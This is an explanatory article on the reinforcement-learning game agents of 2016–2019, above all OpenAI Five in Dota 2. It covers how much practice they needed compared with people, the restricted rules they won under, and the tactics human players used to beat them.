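# Sample inefficiency, restricted games and brittleness in superhuman reinforcement-learning agents

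## What did the game-playing agents of 2016–2019 achieve, and what was inferred from it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, which is higher when things go well. Training adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward for getting a mug into the sink and loses some for breaking it.

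Between 2016 and 2019, two AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, used this method to build agents that beat the best human players at the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, and reached professional level at the video game StarCraft II. Many people inferred that if these results came mainly from computing power, and computing power kept growing, the same method might eventually produce machines with general ability. Whether the games support that conclusion has been disputed ever since.

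### How such an agent learns

In a simple example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Here the policy can be a table that gives the probabilities of taking one stone and two stones for each pile size. The two probabilities start out equal. After each game, the agent gets a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training makes the moves it played slightly more likely if it won and slightly less likely if it lost.

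The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is a current or earlier copy of the agent, so it gets stronger as the agent does. In the stone game, the copies soon learn to take both stones when two remain. After that, a player who faces three stones always loses, because either move leaves a pile that the opponent can clear. Moves that leave three stones therefore start to win, then moves that leave six, and the agent learns to leave a multiple of three without being told the rule.

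Tree search is a separate technique in which the program looks ahead through possible moves before it plays one. With four stones left, it can try taking two and find that the opponent takes the last two and wins. It can then try taking one, find that both of the opponent's replies lose, and choose that move. A program can follow every line to the end from seven stones, but not in Go, which offers about 250 moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes how Monte Carlo tree search, a method from 2006, gets around this by sampling some continuations and deliberately leaving others unexamined. The number of positions the program examines when choosing a move, called "visits", measures how much it looks ahead.

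Go also has too many positions to list in a table, so a neural network takes the table's place. The network is a mathematical function with millions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Whereas a table covers only the positions it contains, a network produces an answer for any position, even one unlike those it met in training, and that answer may be good or bad.

### The record

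Go programs had stalled at the level of strong amateurs, and Plaat recalls that specialists thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. In 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human games and then improved through self-play, and it used Monte Carlo tree search to choose its moves. In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 became famous. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, and players learn from an early age not to play one there. David Silver of DeepMind recalled, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

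AlphaGo Zero (2017) did not train on human games. According to Silver, over 40 days of self-play it discovered the standard corner openings that people had worked out over many centuries, and later dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study. AlphaZero, from the same year, applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. The writer Michael Nielsen stresses that it started with the rules of each game and no hand-made features. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the learning method carried over from Go to chess, but none of the skill did.

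In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies in real time with much of the map hidden. It was trained using records of human games and a league of agents, some of which DeepMind trained specifically to beat others.

OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that their agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each time, the agent chooses among thousands of possible actions. It sees only what is near its own team's units and buildings, so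 it has to infer what the opposing team is doing.

The agent, OpenAI Five, consisted of five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters, one copy per hero. It started from random parameters and used neither human games nor tree search. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions, which was meant to keep it from forgetting how to counter strategies it no longer used. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. Fortune (2019) reported that the first game was competitive and the second was a rout. OpenAI Five was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

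### What OpenAI drew from the result

The length of the game was what researchers had expected to be the obstacle. If a team wins after 20,000 decisions, which of them deserve the credit? Agents of this kind maximise a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.998 a reward loses half its weight after about 346 decisions, which is 46 seconds of Dota. With γ = 0.9997, the value that OpenAI reached in its 2018 training, the half-life is about five minutes. For comparison, OpenAI (2018) gave half a second as the longest half-life in the original paper on Proximal Policy Optimization, the training algorithm it was using.

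Most people in the field, including OpenAI's own researchers, believed that horizons this long would need a new kind of algorithm. The leading candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent plans in large steps and then fills in the small ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and technology chief, explained the intuition in an interview with Brightman (2018), in *Games Pushing AI to New Heights*, by saying that people who think about their careers do not think about every single day. OpenAI instead ran an existing algorithm, which had no such hierarchy, on far more hardware than anyone had used for the purpose, and it worked. Two days after the OG match, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated algorithmic ideas but found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale".

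That sentence is about one problem. People have drawn conclusions from it, some much stronger than others, and an objection that refutes one may not affect another.

**The weak claim** is that more computing power improves play in a game that a computer can simulate. The Dota project supports it well. OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 and later beat OG, an improvement that OpenAI attributed to eight times more training compute. The later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one, although OpenAI admitted that this figure overstates the improvement, because they played on an edition of the game that the earlier version had not trained on. Brockman later told the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI first saw scaling work in this project. He said that the team kept doubling the number of processor cores, performance kept doubling with it, and the trend never stopped.

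When Berner and colleagues made the batches of training data eight times larger, early training went about two and a half times faster. They suspected that the gain would grow later in training, but they did not find the proportional speed-up they had hoped for. After OpenAI Five's match, they trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of their code and settings. It used about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI Five had consumed and won more than 98% of its games against it. This shows how much the level of skill depended on what people had learned during the project about how to use compute. It does not show that compute was unimportant, because much of the original compute had gone into training through ten months of changes to the game, the network and the code.

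Team members also used their knowledge of Dota to choose rewards for things like collecting resources and killing enemy heroes, in addition to the reward for winning. In an earlier experiment with a one-against-one version of Dota, OpenAI based the reward only on the final win or loss, and the agent trained about ten times slower and reached a lower level. None of this contradicts the weak claim, but "scale" in OpenAI's sentence means scale applied to a known algorithm, with a well-chosen reward and a good simulator already in place.

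**The middle claim** extends beyond Dota. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum environment with two teams, provided that hundreds of thousands of copies of it can run in parallel. "Zero-sum" means that one side's gain is the other's loss, and "continuous" excludes board games with discrete turns. These conditions are demanding. A negotiation is not zero-sum, since both parties can gain, and no one can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a hospital. The hypothesis still covers many possible games, but Berner and colleagues had tested it at full scale only on Dota.

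The stone game is "solved" in the strict sense, because a player who starts with seven stones and always leaves a multiple of three will beat anybody. A victory over world champions shows that an agent does well against very strong opponents who play roughly as such opponents usually do. It leaves open how the agent would do against the opponent that suits it least, so the game may not be solved in the strict sense. Berner and colleagues acknowledged this limit, saying that one match could not prove a broad understanding of everything human players might try.

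**The strong claim** is that scale brings general capability, so that if builders keep adding compute, the progress from Go to Dota will continue until systems can do most of what people can do. OpenAI came close to this claim in 2018, when it expressed the hope that systems able to solve complex video games "will be highly general, with applications outside of games". That June, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman told two subcommittees of the US Congress that Dota was among the signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. He said that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, a 300,000-fold increase in six years. He also said that OpenAI did not know whether future increases in compute would be enough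 for AGI, and that confidence in either direction seemed unwise. Fortune noted at the time of the OG match that many researchers thought AGI was decades away.

The best argument for the strong claim drew on evidence from other fields as well as Dota. A month before the match, the reinforcement-learning researcher Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that make use of growing computation, above all search and learning, had overtaken methods built on researchers' own understanding of the subject. On that reading, OpenAI Five was one more case. OpenAI also had a second case of its own, which Brockman described at an exhibition match in August 2018. In *OpenAI Five intro*, he said that the same technology had learned to control a robotic hand, a task no one could program manually.

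Both arguments concern the generality of a method. The network that controlled the hand learned from its own simulated practice at turning a block, and the network that played Dota could not manipulate a block. A method that can learn many tasks, one at a time and with a simulator for each, is a real achievement, but it is different from a single system that can handle tasks it was not trained for. The strong claim needs a reason to expect that the method will lead to such a system, and the game results alone do not provide one.

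Critics objected to this inference on four grounds. First, the agents needed vastly more practice than a person does (about 45,000 years of simulated play for OpenAI Five), and that much practice is hard to get outside a simulator. Second, they won under restricted rules, which in Dota allowed only a small part of the full cast of heroes. Third, their skill transferred poorly, so changes to a game that a human player would easily adapt to could ruin their play. Fourth, opponents far weaker than a champion could find odd strategies that beat them.

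## How much practice did the agents need, compared with people?

The objection about practice concerns sample efficiency, which is how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. OpenAI and DeepMind both published how much their agents had played, but they used different units (years, games and video frames), and even a "year" can mean more than one thing.

### The accounts of simulated play

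Two days after the match against OG, OpenAI said OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. It had played about 10,000 years by August 2018, when it lost to professionals at The International, the game's world championship. The average was 250 years a day, which matches the total because training ran for only 180 days of the ten months. Berner and colleagues explain that restarts and reversals took up the rest.

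This much practice came from running many games at once. Each game ran at about half real time, because at that speed the machines could run slightly more than twice as many. Fitting 250 years of play into a day at that speed takes more than 180,000 simultaneous games.

Each team has five heroes, so a year of Dota could mean a year of matches or a year of play by one hero. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* says the June 2018 version played 180 years a day, or 900 if each of the five bots is counted separately. NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision* gives the same two figures. OpenAI's own figure at the time was 180, so its later total of 45,000 years almost certainly counts matches, and would be 225,000 if each hero were counted separately.

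For StarCraft II, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training. This version beat two professionals in December 2018. A later version reached Grandmaster, the highest league. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that this version's 12 agents trained for 44 days. The system processed about 50,000 steps per second for each agent and used each step twice, and an agent took a step about every 370 milliseconds. Those numbers imply roughly 1,100 years of play per agent. Each agent's skill also depended on the other agents it trained against and on the human games it first learned to imitate. DeepMind used 971,000 recorded human games for the imitation, or about 18 years of matches at roughly ten minutes each.

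Practice at board games is measured in games played. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go in a three-day training run, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, and about 30 million in a 40-day run, according to *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. In chess, AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours and was superhuman after about 20 million, according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). A person who played ten games of Go every day for 40 years would finish about 146,000. AlphaGo Zero played about 34 times that many in its three-day run and about 200 times that many in the longer one. These counts exclude the positions the program examined in a tree search before each move, just as a person's count excludes the moves they read ahead.

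Researchers have also tested many agents on Atari console games from around 1980, usually training them for 200 million frames per game. The games run at 60 frames per second, so this is about 926 hours, or 38.5 days, of continuous play. That is a tiny fraction of the Dota figure, but an Atari game is also much easier to learn than Dota.

### The ratio for Dota

In June 2018, Greg Brockman said in The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* that if a person needs between 12,000 and 20,000 hours to become a professional, the agents "play 100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". The range is an assumption, and "lifetime" here means the practice needed to become a professional.

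For OpenAI Five's whole training, the calculation is:

45,000 years × 8,760 hours ≈ 394 million hours

394 million ÷ 20,000 ≈ 20,000

394 million ÷ 12,000 ≈ 33,000

The agent therefore played roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as a professional. There is a case for multiplying both numbers by five, to about 100,000 and 164,000, because a person controls one hero per match while the network learned from the decisions of all five. The lower figures are more cautious. OpenAI trained a second agent with about a fifth of the compute. If its play shrank in proportion, it would still have needed about 4,000 to 6,600 times a professional's practice.

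### Why the methods use so much

After each batch of play, training changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to an average of terms like this:

Âₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gave to action aₜ after observations oₜ. The gradient symbol ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The estimated advantage, Âₜ, is how much better the later results were than the agent had predicted. It replaces the +1 or −1 of the stone game.

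Âₜ is hard to estimate accurately because what happens after one decision also depends on thousands of others. If retreating instead of fighting at one moment raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, someone judging only by final results would have to compare win rates over n games with a retreat and n games with a fight. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so the one-point gap is twice the error only when n reaches 20,000. That is 40,000 games in all, or 30,000 hours of Dota at 45 minutes each, which is more than a professional plays in a whole career by Brockman's estimate. A person who loses a fight can often see why at once, without comparing results across many games.

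OpenAI Five did not have to learn quite so slowly, because it learned about many decisions at once from the same games and earned rewards along the way. Its network also learned to estimate how well a game was going, which made it possible to evaluate an action before the game ended. These estimates were still noisy, so training averaged over a great many of them. At the peak, Berner and colleagues used 2,949,120 time steps for a single update of the network. A time step lasts 0.133 seconds, so each of these updates drew on about 109 hours of Dota. A professional's entire practice would have provided enough data for between 110 and 183 of them.

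Reward also cannot strengthen a good strategy until the agent has tried it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. It would have to find a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance before aircraft improved its results. This is why DeepMind relied on human games. In a smaller experiment, agents with full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents without any reached 149 after up to ten billion steps of training. On the same scale, the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent scored 418 and a program that never acts scored 0.

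Another reason is that this kind of training needs fresh data. The formula above assumes that the current policy chose the action. Games played by an older version contain situations that the current one may no longer reach and choices it may no longer make. Early in the Dota project, the machines finished whole games before sending them for training. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and Berner and colleagues found that what the network learned from it was often "useless or destructive". In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of game time. Delays of just a few minutes slowed learning significantly.

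An agent might need less play if it learned from the same data more than once. Berner and colleagues tested this by training several agents that differed only in how often they reused data, each for about a week and at an eighth of the scale of their second full training run. They compared how many updates each agent needed to reach fixed levels of skill. Reusing data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and reusing it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. They had warned that an agent trained too often on the same data can overfit by learning the peculiarities of those games. The result covers only early training with one algorithm, but it explains why OpenAI used each sample about once in all its experiments.

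### How much of the appetite was a choice?

OpenAI had good reason not to limit its agents' practice, because it could simulate as much Dota as it was willing to pay for, while its researchers' time was scarce. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, a member of the team said that scaling up algorithms they already had was usually the fastest way to improve results, and that a good engineer was worth more to them than someone who spent months on exotic models.

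The reuse experiment suggests that training on each sample more than once would have done little to reduce the amount of play the agents needed. The experiment measures speed by the number of updates. If an agent uses every sample twice and needs twice as many updates, it takes twice as long and requires just as much new play as before. If it uses every sample three times and still needs only twice as many updates, it requires a third less new play.

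OpenAI clearly used more play to save time when it chose larger batches. Making the batches eight times larger sped up early training about 2.5 times, but the agent then needed 3.2 times as much Dota to reach the same skill. Berner and colleagues estimated that with the smaller batches their second agent would have needed five months instead of two. If the speed-up grows later in training, as they suspected, the factor for the whole run is lower than 3.2. Even a factor of 3.2 would account for very little of a ratio of 20,000.

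Other algorithms work better with old data. AlphaStar's training corrected for the difference between old and current policies and used all its data twice. DeepMind's early Atari agent stored its past play and trained on each frame about eight times. A change of method also helped in Go. AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games and 4 specialised processors, compared with 30 million games and 48 processors for its predecessor. David Silver took this as evidence that algorithms matter much more than data and computation. Researchers have since cut the amount of play needed for Atari much further. The Dota ratio therefore describes one method that OpenAI had the means to use at large scale, and doesn't show the least practice that reinforcement learning needs in general.

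In its post on the OG match, OpenAI acknowledged that needing massive experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", and named reducing the amount needed as a next challenge. It also pointed out that what its robotic hand system learned in simulation had transferred to a physical robot, which is a fair reply for tasks that can be simulated well.

### Is the comparison fair?

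People bring prior knowledge to a new game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues, is the best-known discussion of this. Its example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding hazards and the cold water. DeepMind's early Atari agent trained on the game for the standard 200 million frames. A professional games tester practiced for about two hours, nearly 500 times less, but the agent scored less than 10% of the tester's score.

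Improved versions of the agent later came close to the tester's score, but they still learned slowly. After five hours, one was below 2% of the human level, hardly better than random play. Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and both beat the tester's average within 20 minutes. This was an informal trial with two players who knew what they wanted to show, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

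Lake and colleagues attribute the gap to what people know before they start playing. A newcomer to Frostbite sees birds, water and a half-built igloo, expects objects to keep moving the way they are moving, and guesses the goal. The agent has to work out from coloured pixels and a changing score that there are objects. On this account, the agent spent much of its 926 hours learning things that the tester had known since infancy.

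Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested that idea in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. A prior here is knowledge a player has before the game begins. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, and made versions with the same rules and layout but different graphics. Some versions replaced the recognisable pictures with plain blocks of colour, so that nothing looked like a ladder or an enemy. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. People took about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 when the graphics removed most of the familiar cues.

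In the study, losing the meaning of the pictures slowed people down, but losing more general cues hurt them more, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating or that similar-looking things behave in similar ways. In a simpler comparison that changed only the textures, people took twice as long on the changed version, while a reinforcement-learning agent did about equally well on both because it had never used the cues.

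Prior knowledge is therefore a large part of the human advantage in a new game, but not all of it. People became at least ten times slower without most of their usual cues, and a tenfold slowdown is small compared with the ratios above. They also kept some knowledge that no change of graphics can remove, such as knowing that a game has a goal and that they can reach it by pressing keys.

Defenders of the agents argue that people may have needed more training than the agents did, if hundreds of millions of years of evolution and many years of childhood count as training. Childhood, at least, is easy to include. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours. Even if all those hours counted as Dota practice, OpenAI Five would still have played more than 3,000 times as much as a professional.

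Evolution's contribution is harder to count, since nobody knows how to convert a million years of primate life into hours of Dota. But no player's ancestors practised Dota, and what people inherit is general enough to help them play games, cook and drive. A from-scratch agent, one that starts from random parameters and learns only from its own task, has to repeat its full training for every new game, as AlphaZero did when it moved from Go to chess. So the reply does show that the ratio of 20,000 is a poor measure of how much better the brain's way of learning is, but the agent still needs just as much practice. The nearest thing machines have to such an inheritance is pre-training on broad data, which OpenAI Five did not have.

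People also learn from one another, so counting one person's hours of play leaves out part of how they learned. OpenAI noticed that its agent kept giving up its own safest part of the map to take over the enemy's. The professional commentator Blitz said he had learned this tactic only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it, whereas the agent found it without being told. Perhaps the agent should therefore be compared with everyone who had worked on the game. Berner and colleagues report that between half a million and a million people were playing Dota 2 at any moment between 2013 and 2019. With ten players to a match, that could be as much as 50,000 to 100,000 years of matches every year. On that estimate, OpenAI Five rediscovered much of professional strategy, and added some of its own, in less play than the community completed in a year. Most of those people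 were not looking for new strategies, and each could learn the others' useful discoveries from a sentence. Even so, the agent looks far less wasteful when its practice is compared with what the community needed to discover strategies than with what one person needs to learn them.

### A comparison on equal terms

Few of these comparisons had people and agents play exactly the same game. *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did. In the PlayTrain system, a language model writes small browser games, and agents train on the same files that people play. The researchers recruited 20 participants online and gave each 100 seconds on each of eight games, with no instructions except the controls. Some were copies of well-known older games such as Breakout, Asteroids and Flappy Bird. Everybody played identical levels, and the participants' average score became the target for the agents.

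Two standard algorithms then trained from scratch on each game. They were Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI Five had used, and IMPALA, which DeepMind published in 2018. In six of the eight games, at least one of them reached the human average. Only PPO reached it in Flappy Bird, after one million steps, and only IMPALA reached it in CoinRun, a running and jumping game, after 81 million. Neither reached it in Caveflyer or in VVVVVV, where the player moves by reversing gravity.

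If a step is one frame and the games run at 60 frames a second, the usual rate in a browser, 100 seconds of human play is 6,000 steps. On those assumptions, PPO needed about 170 times as much play as a person in Flappy Bird, and IMPALA about 13,500 times as much in CoinRun. The human average includes the participants' first attempts, so it isn't an expert standard. On the other hand, some participants had probably come across Flappy Bird or Breakout before, and the researchers used the same settings for every game instead of tuning the algorithms to each one. Truong and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of what their system can do. The algorithms are several years old, so the results are better evidence about the methods of the Dota era than about the best available in 2026.

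The same experiment shows why so many researchers could tolerate the inefficiency. With this kind of network, PlayTrain runs IMPALA at about 350,000 steps per second on one machine with four graphics processors, so the 81 million steps in CoinRun take around four minutes. A single copy of the game running in real time would take more than two weeks.

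## Under what restrictions did the Dota and StarCraft agents win, and how did people beat them?

OpenAI's agents never played the full game of Dota 2. OpenAI removed the parts it had not yet got working, restored many of them over the following months, and published the rules of each match with its result. The rules matter because a win is evidence only about the version of the game played.

### One hero against one

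Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases in Dota. Small computer-controlled units called creeps walk down the lanes in a constant stream and attack whatever they meet, and towers guard the lanes. OpenAI's first agent played a one-against-one variant used in some tournaments. On 11 August 2017 it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes the match as a win "under standard tournament rules". OpenAI had added no simplifications, but the variant leaves out much of the full game, including teammates.

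OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in private games that week, the bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0 and Sumail, a top one-against-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. A few days earlier another professional, Pajkatt, had lost to it 2–1. He won his one game by buying a magic wand, which restores health, much earlier than players usually do. The bot was good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with that item so early. Pajkatt baited it into attacking and then healed himself. OpenAI then added this early purchase to the list of purchases the bots could make in training.

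OpenAI also set up the bot at an event at The International, where people played more than 1,000 games and tried to beat it by any means they could think of. Three methods worked:

- A player could lure the bot's creeps into a chase just as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens of them were following the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell by attrition.
- A player could buy two cheap items, one of which slows the enemy while the other speeds up the buyer, and use the extra speed to get a quick first kill. One more kill won the game.
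- Several very strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

OpenAI thought it could fix each of these in the same way as Pajkatt's trick, but it did not think that would be enough for the 5v5 game, where such surprises are a normal part of play and an agent has to handle situations it has never seen.

### From five fixed heroes to The International

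When OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams in June 2018, both sides had to use the same five heroes. OpenAI had also banned invisibility, several items, wards (which let a team see part of the map) and Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that teams compete to kill. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items from the shop. In the normal game at the time, a team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill.

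OpenAI conceded in June that wards and Roshan are "central components of professional-level play". It also wrote that the limit on heroes made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, but less so from ordinary public games. Under these rules the agent beat a team of OpenAI employees and a team from Valve, the company that makes Dota. It also won two of its first three games against each of two other teams, an amateur one at the 93rd percentile of players and a semi-professional one at the 99th.

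Many of the bans were gone by 5 August, when OpenAI held a public match called the Benchmark. The pool had grown to 18 heroes, and the two teams drafted from it, choosing heroes in turns. Wards, Roshan and invisibility were allowed again, but couriers were still invulnerable. OpenAI had also raised the agent's average reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and noticed no change in how it played.

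OpenAI Five faced five players at the 99.95th percentile, four of whom had played professionally. To draft its heroes, the network estimated its chance of winning from the opening moment of a game for each of the 11 million possible match-ups, and a search program then picked the heroes that led to the best match-ups (OpenAI, 2018). After the first draft the estimate was 95%, although the line-ups looked about even to the human observers. OpenAI Five won that game in under 22 minutes. It won the second, where the estimate was 76.2%, in under 25 minutes.

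For the third game, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a weak line-up. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The estimate rose as high as 17%, but OpenAI Five lost after almost 36 minutes. The network learned to make these estimates from self-play, so at the start of a game they mostly reflect the line-ups rather than the human opponents. The range from 95% to 2.9% suggests that the draft had a large effect on the outcome, and a program could draft from a pool of 18 heroes by brute force.

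Four days later OpenAI Five played three private games against Team Secret, a leading professional team. It won the first in 17 minutes and lost the other two, although it still had the extra couriers.

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International on 22 and 23 August, the first to paiN Gaming, one of the 18 teams in that year's tournament, and the second to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists what had changed since the Benchmark: a third party had chosen the line-ups, the opponents were much better, and each team now had a single courier that the enemy could kill. The extra couriers had kept bringing healing items, so the agent's heroes could press forward without going home to recover, a style that many observers had said did not look like real Dota. OpenAI Five had trained with one courier for only six days.

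OpenAI reported that the agent had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both losses, and didn't believe that the courier change had caused them. The agent's two earlier defeats by Team Secret, a top team, support this view because they came under the more generous rule. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* pointed out that the five bots seemed to avoid splitting up, which is a handicap on a map that takes a long time to cross. Berner and colleagues describe a related weakness in earlier versions, which looked for large group fights from the start. These versions won quickly if the fights went well, but could not recover if the other team avoided fighting and gathered resources instead. All five of the agent's losses in August 2018 lasted more than 35 minutes.

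### The match against OG

Berner and colleagues list the agent's major matches with their rules. Taken together they look like this:

| Date | Opponent | Rules | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | Same five heroes on both sides, extra couriers, no invisibility | 4–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | Two drafts, one line-up chosen by the audience, extra couriers | 2–1 |
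| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | Drafts, extra couriers | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | Line-ups set in advance, one courier | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | Two set line-ups, one draft | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | One set line-up, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | Drafts | 3–0 |
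| 13 April 2019 | OG | Drafts | 2–0 |

After The International, the agent won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. Five of those games used set line-ups or gave both sides the same heroes, so its wins did not depend on the drafting program.

The program did help against OG. In the first game, the agent's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, which it rated as a mistake, and rose again after OG's second and third. OG's players had learned the heroes' values in a game where all 117 were available. Just after the match, the researcher Alex Irpan wrote that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world by then, but he didn't think this mattered much because the agent had also beaten other professional teams.

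Several limits still applied. Players chose from 17 heroes. OpenAI had dropped another, Lich, when a game update changed his abilities. Nobody could use the few items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, such as Manta Style and Helm of the Dominator. OpenAI used hand-written scripts to buy the bots' items, choose which abilities to improve, select which items to keep ready for use and direct the courier.

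The agent also received about 16,000 numbers describing everything its team could see, whereas a human player looks at a screen and has to move the view and click on things to find the same information. Berner and colleagues chose this because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing the picture for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. They did not believe it gave the agent a significant advantage. The agent's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests, and they thought a person in a real match would probably be slower. The agent's reaction time was close enough to a human's that it probably mattered little. It is harder to rule out that seeing everything at once helped, because human players constantly have to decide where to look.

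The scripts gave the agent sensible purchases that it didn't have to discover, but they followed a fixed plan whatever the opponents did. They could also interfere with what the network had learned. In a Reddit Q&A, where OpenAI's nadipity relayed answers from colleagues, someone asked why the bots sometimes placed four wards on one spot. One team member's theory was that the bots were emptying their inventories to make room for other items.

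After the match, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein of OG told the commentator Purge that OG would surely win at least one of five more games. He thought that with 50 they would start winning "very very reliably", because the agent had flaws in how it dealt with vision. OG never got to play those games, but OpenAI let the public play against the agent a few days later.

### Did the missing heroes matter?

The hero limit drew the most criticism. It is easy to make it sound enormous by counting line-ups. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 17 heroes, one team can take any five and the other any five of the remaining twelve:

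C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896

With 117 heroes the number is

C(117, 5) × C(112, 5) ≈ 167.5 million × 134.2 million ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶

The full game therefore allows about 4.6 billion times as many pairings of teams, but it isn't that many times as hard to learn, because nobody learns one pairing at a time. A professional with 20,000 hours of practice has played about 27,000 games at 45 minutes each, too few to meet even 1% of the pairings that 17 heroes allow. Players cope with new pairings because a hero's abilities work the same way in every line-up, and because much of what they know, such as when to retreat, applies to every hero.

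A single network controlled all the heroes, so the agent could also share knowledge between line-ups. OpenAI reported "very little slowdown" in training when it expanded the pool from 5 heroes to 18. This raised the number of possible pairings from one, with the same five heroes on both sides, to 11 million. The expansion would have been infeasible if training time had grown with the number of pairings.

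Other ways of counting give much smaller ratios. The full game has about seven times as many heroes, so each hero would appear in about a seventh as many training games. If the difficulty lies in how pairs of heroes interact, there are about 50 times as many pairs to learn (6,786 among 117 heroes, compared with 136 among 17). The extra training needed depends on how much of the skill is specific to a hero or a combination, which researchers can only determine by experiment.

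OpenAI said from the beginning that most of the restrictions covered things it hadn't integrated yet. Its progress in the summer of 2018 supports this. In about two months it added wards, Roshan, drafting and 13 heroes, work that many commenters had expected to take another year.

Berner and colleagues later tested the effect of pool size by training agents with pools of up to 80 heroes and comparing how quickly they improved. With 80 heroes, early training was about 20% slower than with 17, even though each hero got less than a quarter as much practice. They hypothesised that an agent could reach the same high level with the larger pool in about 20% more training time. But all the test games used only the five heroes of the smallest pool, so they don't show how well the agent played the other 75. The experiment also covered only the early stages of training, when an agent is learning to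 move, fight and gather resources. Those skills carry over between heroes more easily than the finer skills that separate a professional from a good amateur.

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training at full scale with pools of up to 25 heroes. The agent's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI had not had time to find out why, but suggested that the network might be too small, that training might need a better way of matching opponents, or that the new heroes might need more time to catch up with the old ones. It called these problems "fundamentally solvable".

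Both results make sense if general skills come quickly and hero-specific ones come slowly. In that case, the 20% figure is too optimistic for professional play, but nothing suggests a hard limit. OpenAI retired the agent from competition after April 2019 without testing this further.

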